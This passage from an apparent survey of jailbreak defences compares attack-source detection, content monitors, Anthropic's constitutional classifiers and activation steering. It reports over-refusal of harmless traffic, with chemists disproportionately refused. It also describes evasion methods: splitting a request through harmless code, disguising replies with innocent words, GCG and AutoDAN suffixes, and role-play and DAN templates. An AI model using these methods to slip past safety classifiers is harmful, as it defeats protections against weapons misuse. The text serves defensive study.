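Suppose the only known sources are personas and ciphers. If the prompts have a typical p-value of 0.05 for personas and 0.5 for ciphers, the evidence against each source (the negative natural logarithm of its p-value) is 3.0 and 0.7. The smaller figure is 0.7, so the prompts could well be ciphers. If the p-values are 0.05 and 0.02, the figures are 3.0 and 3.9, and neither source explains the prompts well. The test raises an alarm if the smallest figure stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, which takes twelve prompts in all.

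This version detected 46% of unseen sources, and a version that used the whole history of the stream detected 65%. Adding either to an existing guardrail increased the share of originally successful attacks that were stopped by 7 to 10 percentage points. The test works best on sources far from all the known ones, whereas ordinary detectors tend to do best on attacks that resemble their training data, so the two could complement each other.

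However, a harmless conversation doesn't match any known attack either. The method therefore needs a stream of prompts that the defender already believes to be attacks, and it can only show whether they are a new kind. It also needs several prompts in a row from one source, so it can't help with an attack that succeeds on the first try.

### Judging the content instead

A different approach is to look at what the attacker is trying to get instead of how they ask. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that does this alongside their detector. When a reply looks harmful, the monitor separates the user's request from the text around it, then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text. If the model's answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak, whatever it looks like.

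The monitor did worse than the detector on familiar attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts and 95.9% of those that drew harmful replies. But on the two machine-made attacks, it caught four to five times as many prompts as the detector did: 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. It missed the rest mostly because it couldn't separate the request from the gibberish that followed. It also works too late to stop the first harmful reply, so it is better suited to discovering attacks than to blocking them.

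Anthropic has taken the content-based approach furthest. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written list of permitted and restricted content, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of examples of both kinds of content, and the team trains one classifier on prompts and another on replies. The second classifier checks each reply as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway through.

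To test a prototype defense, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions. About 183 people made a serious attempt, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for it to be used in a product.

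A refined version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The tests included 5,681 attempts built from techniques that the team had left out when varying the training examples, and some of these techniques were entirely new. This is among the best evidence that a defence can handle unfamiliar techniques, though human attackers never targeted the refined version directly.

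Although the constitution defines what these classifiers should block, their training still draws on known categories of jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues varied the training examples with translation, paraphrasing, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these. They also had a language model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. When they used more of these transformations but kept the amount of training data fixed, the classifiers generally improved. This is close to a test of whether variety of technique helps, but they chose the transformations from a toolkit rather than sampling them from a taxonomy.

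*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that attackers later found. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material, such as a long piece of code, and have the model put them together. They could also have the model disguise its reply, for instance by using innocent words for sensitive chemicals. The classifier for replies received only the disguised text, with nothing to show what the words stood for. The successor therefore checks the prompt and the reply together. It also screens every conversation with a probe on the model's own activations, which takes little compute, and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier.

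| Version | Result under attack | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% |
| Refined version | Blocked over 95% of automated attempts | 0.38 points above the unprotected model |
| 2026 version | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts (1,736 hours) | 0.05% |

The 2026 version's discovery rate, 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, is lower than the 0.019 measured for the older design. But the newer rate is based on a single discovery, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.028, above the older figure. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools. All these systems cover a narrow range of hazards, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and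 nuclear weapons, where it is easier to write down what to block than for, say, manipulation.

*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at ICML 2026, goes further with a defence that uses no knowledge of jailbreak strategies. It starts with the activations a model produces when it refuses a harmful request. Training then alternates between two steps. The first pushes these activations in various directions to imitate a jailbroken state, without using any real jailbreak prompts. The second trains a steering mechanism to push the imitations back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. In tests on three models and six well-known families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%.

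All six attack families were held out of the defence's training. The result fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that several kinds of attack weaken the same refusal feature. The defence may work less well on attacks that don't rely on weakening that feature, such as a coded request that the model never represents as harmful. The model's handling of harmless requests reportedly stays "largely unchanged", but that is hard to weigh against the low attack success rate without knowing how many of those requests the model refuses. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so a company that only rents a model can't use it.

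### Who gets refused by mistake

The refusal figures are only weak evidence for judging content, because they come from very different prompts. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, which judge content, refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic, while the specialised jailbreak detectors in *BELLS-O* flag a median of 50.4% of harmless prompts. If one ordinary conversation in a thousand contains a harmless request phrased like a jailbreak, a filter that blocked half of those and nothing else would also refuse 0.05% of traffic. A fair comparison would run both kinds of filter on the same ordinary traffic and the same difficult harmless prompts.

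The two approaches also tend to inconvenience different people. Filters that react to form will flag role-players, novelists and programmers with strange-looking data, while those that react to content will flag people who work near the restricted subject. Sharma and colleagues found that their refined classifiers refused more harmless questions about chemistry than about other subjects. Refusals can be a serious nuisance to chemists even when the overall refusal rate is tiny, because chemists send only a small share of the traffic.

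### Whether new attacks are made of old parts

Taxonomies would be much more useful against new attacks if most of those attacks recombined known techniques, because defenders could prepare by studying the techniques. Some evidence suggests that they do. Anthropic's first classifiers were vulnerable to two methods, splitting a request and disguising the answer, and both ideas appear in older taxonomies. Ming and colleagues observe that many new techniques express familiar harmful intent in an unfamiliar form. The people who attacked Anthropic's prototype mostly used known methods, including role-play, encoding, gradual escalation and DAN templates.

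Almost any attack can be described afterwards as a recombination of known parts if the definitions are loose enough, as with fake reasoning and requests in verse. The claim that new attacks recombine known parts can be tested only if researchers fix the list of parts first and then check whether later attacks require additions. Machine-found suffixes would be hard to fit into any list made from forum prompts.

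Even if the argument is right, a filter that recognises every part may still miss the combination. Sharma and colleagues, for example, had already trained Anthropic's prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a coded reply. Attackers could still get through by splitting the request and disguising the answer, so that the prompt and the reply each looked harmless. The dangerous meaning was clear only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the classifier's input. Adding another category to its training data might not have had the same effect.

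A second difficulty is that the parts of an attack, such as personas and required formats, are also common in harmless prompts. A filter therefore has to learn which combinations are dangerous, and the techniques that Timm and colleagues collected can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

A direct test would train a detector on single techniques and then try it on pairs. If a detector catches a share *a* of attacks with one technique and *b* of attacks with another, and has an independent chance of noticing each, it should catch this share of the pairs:

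expected share = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

A detector that catches 90% of personas and 80% of encodings should catch 98% of attacks that use both, if its misses are independent. If it caught only 60%, combining the two would be making them harder to detect. *BELLS-O* includes a dataset that could support this comparison, with 148 building blocks that appear singly, in pairs and in larger random combinations. However, the dataset applies them to only one harmless request, so its false alarm rate depends on a single sentence. The held-out test by Sharma and colleagues did nearly the opposite, training classifiers on some combinations and testing them on new parts.

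Recombining attack techniques also makes the model's answers less accurate, because every extra layer gives the model more to do. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer. An attacker who gets past the classifier this way therefore gets noticeably worse answers, and may not know which ones are wrong. But the second attack reduced accuracy far more than the first, so attackers who keep trying combinations may find some that reduce it very little.
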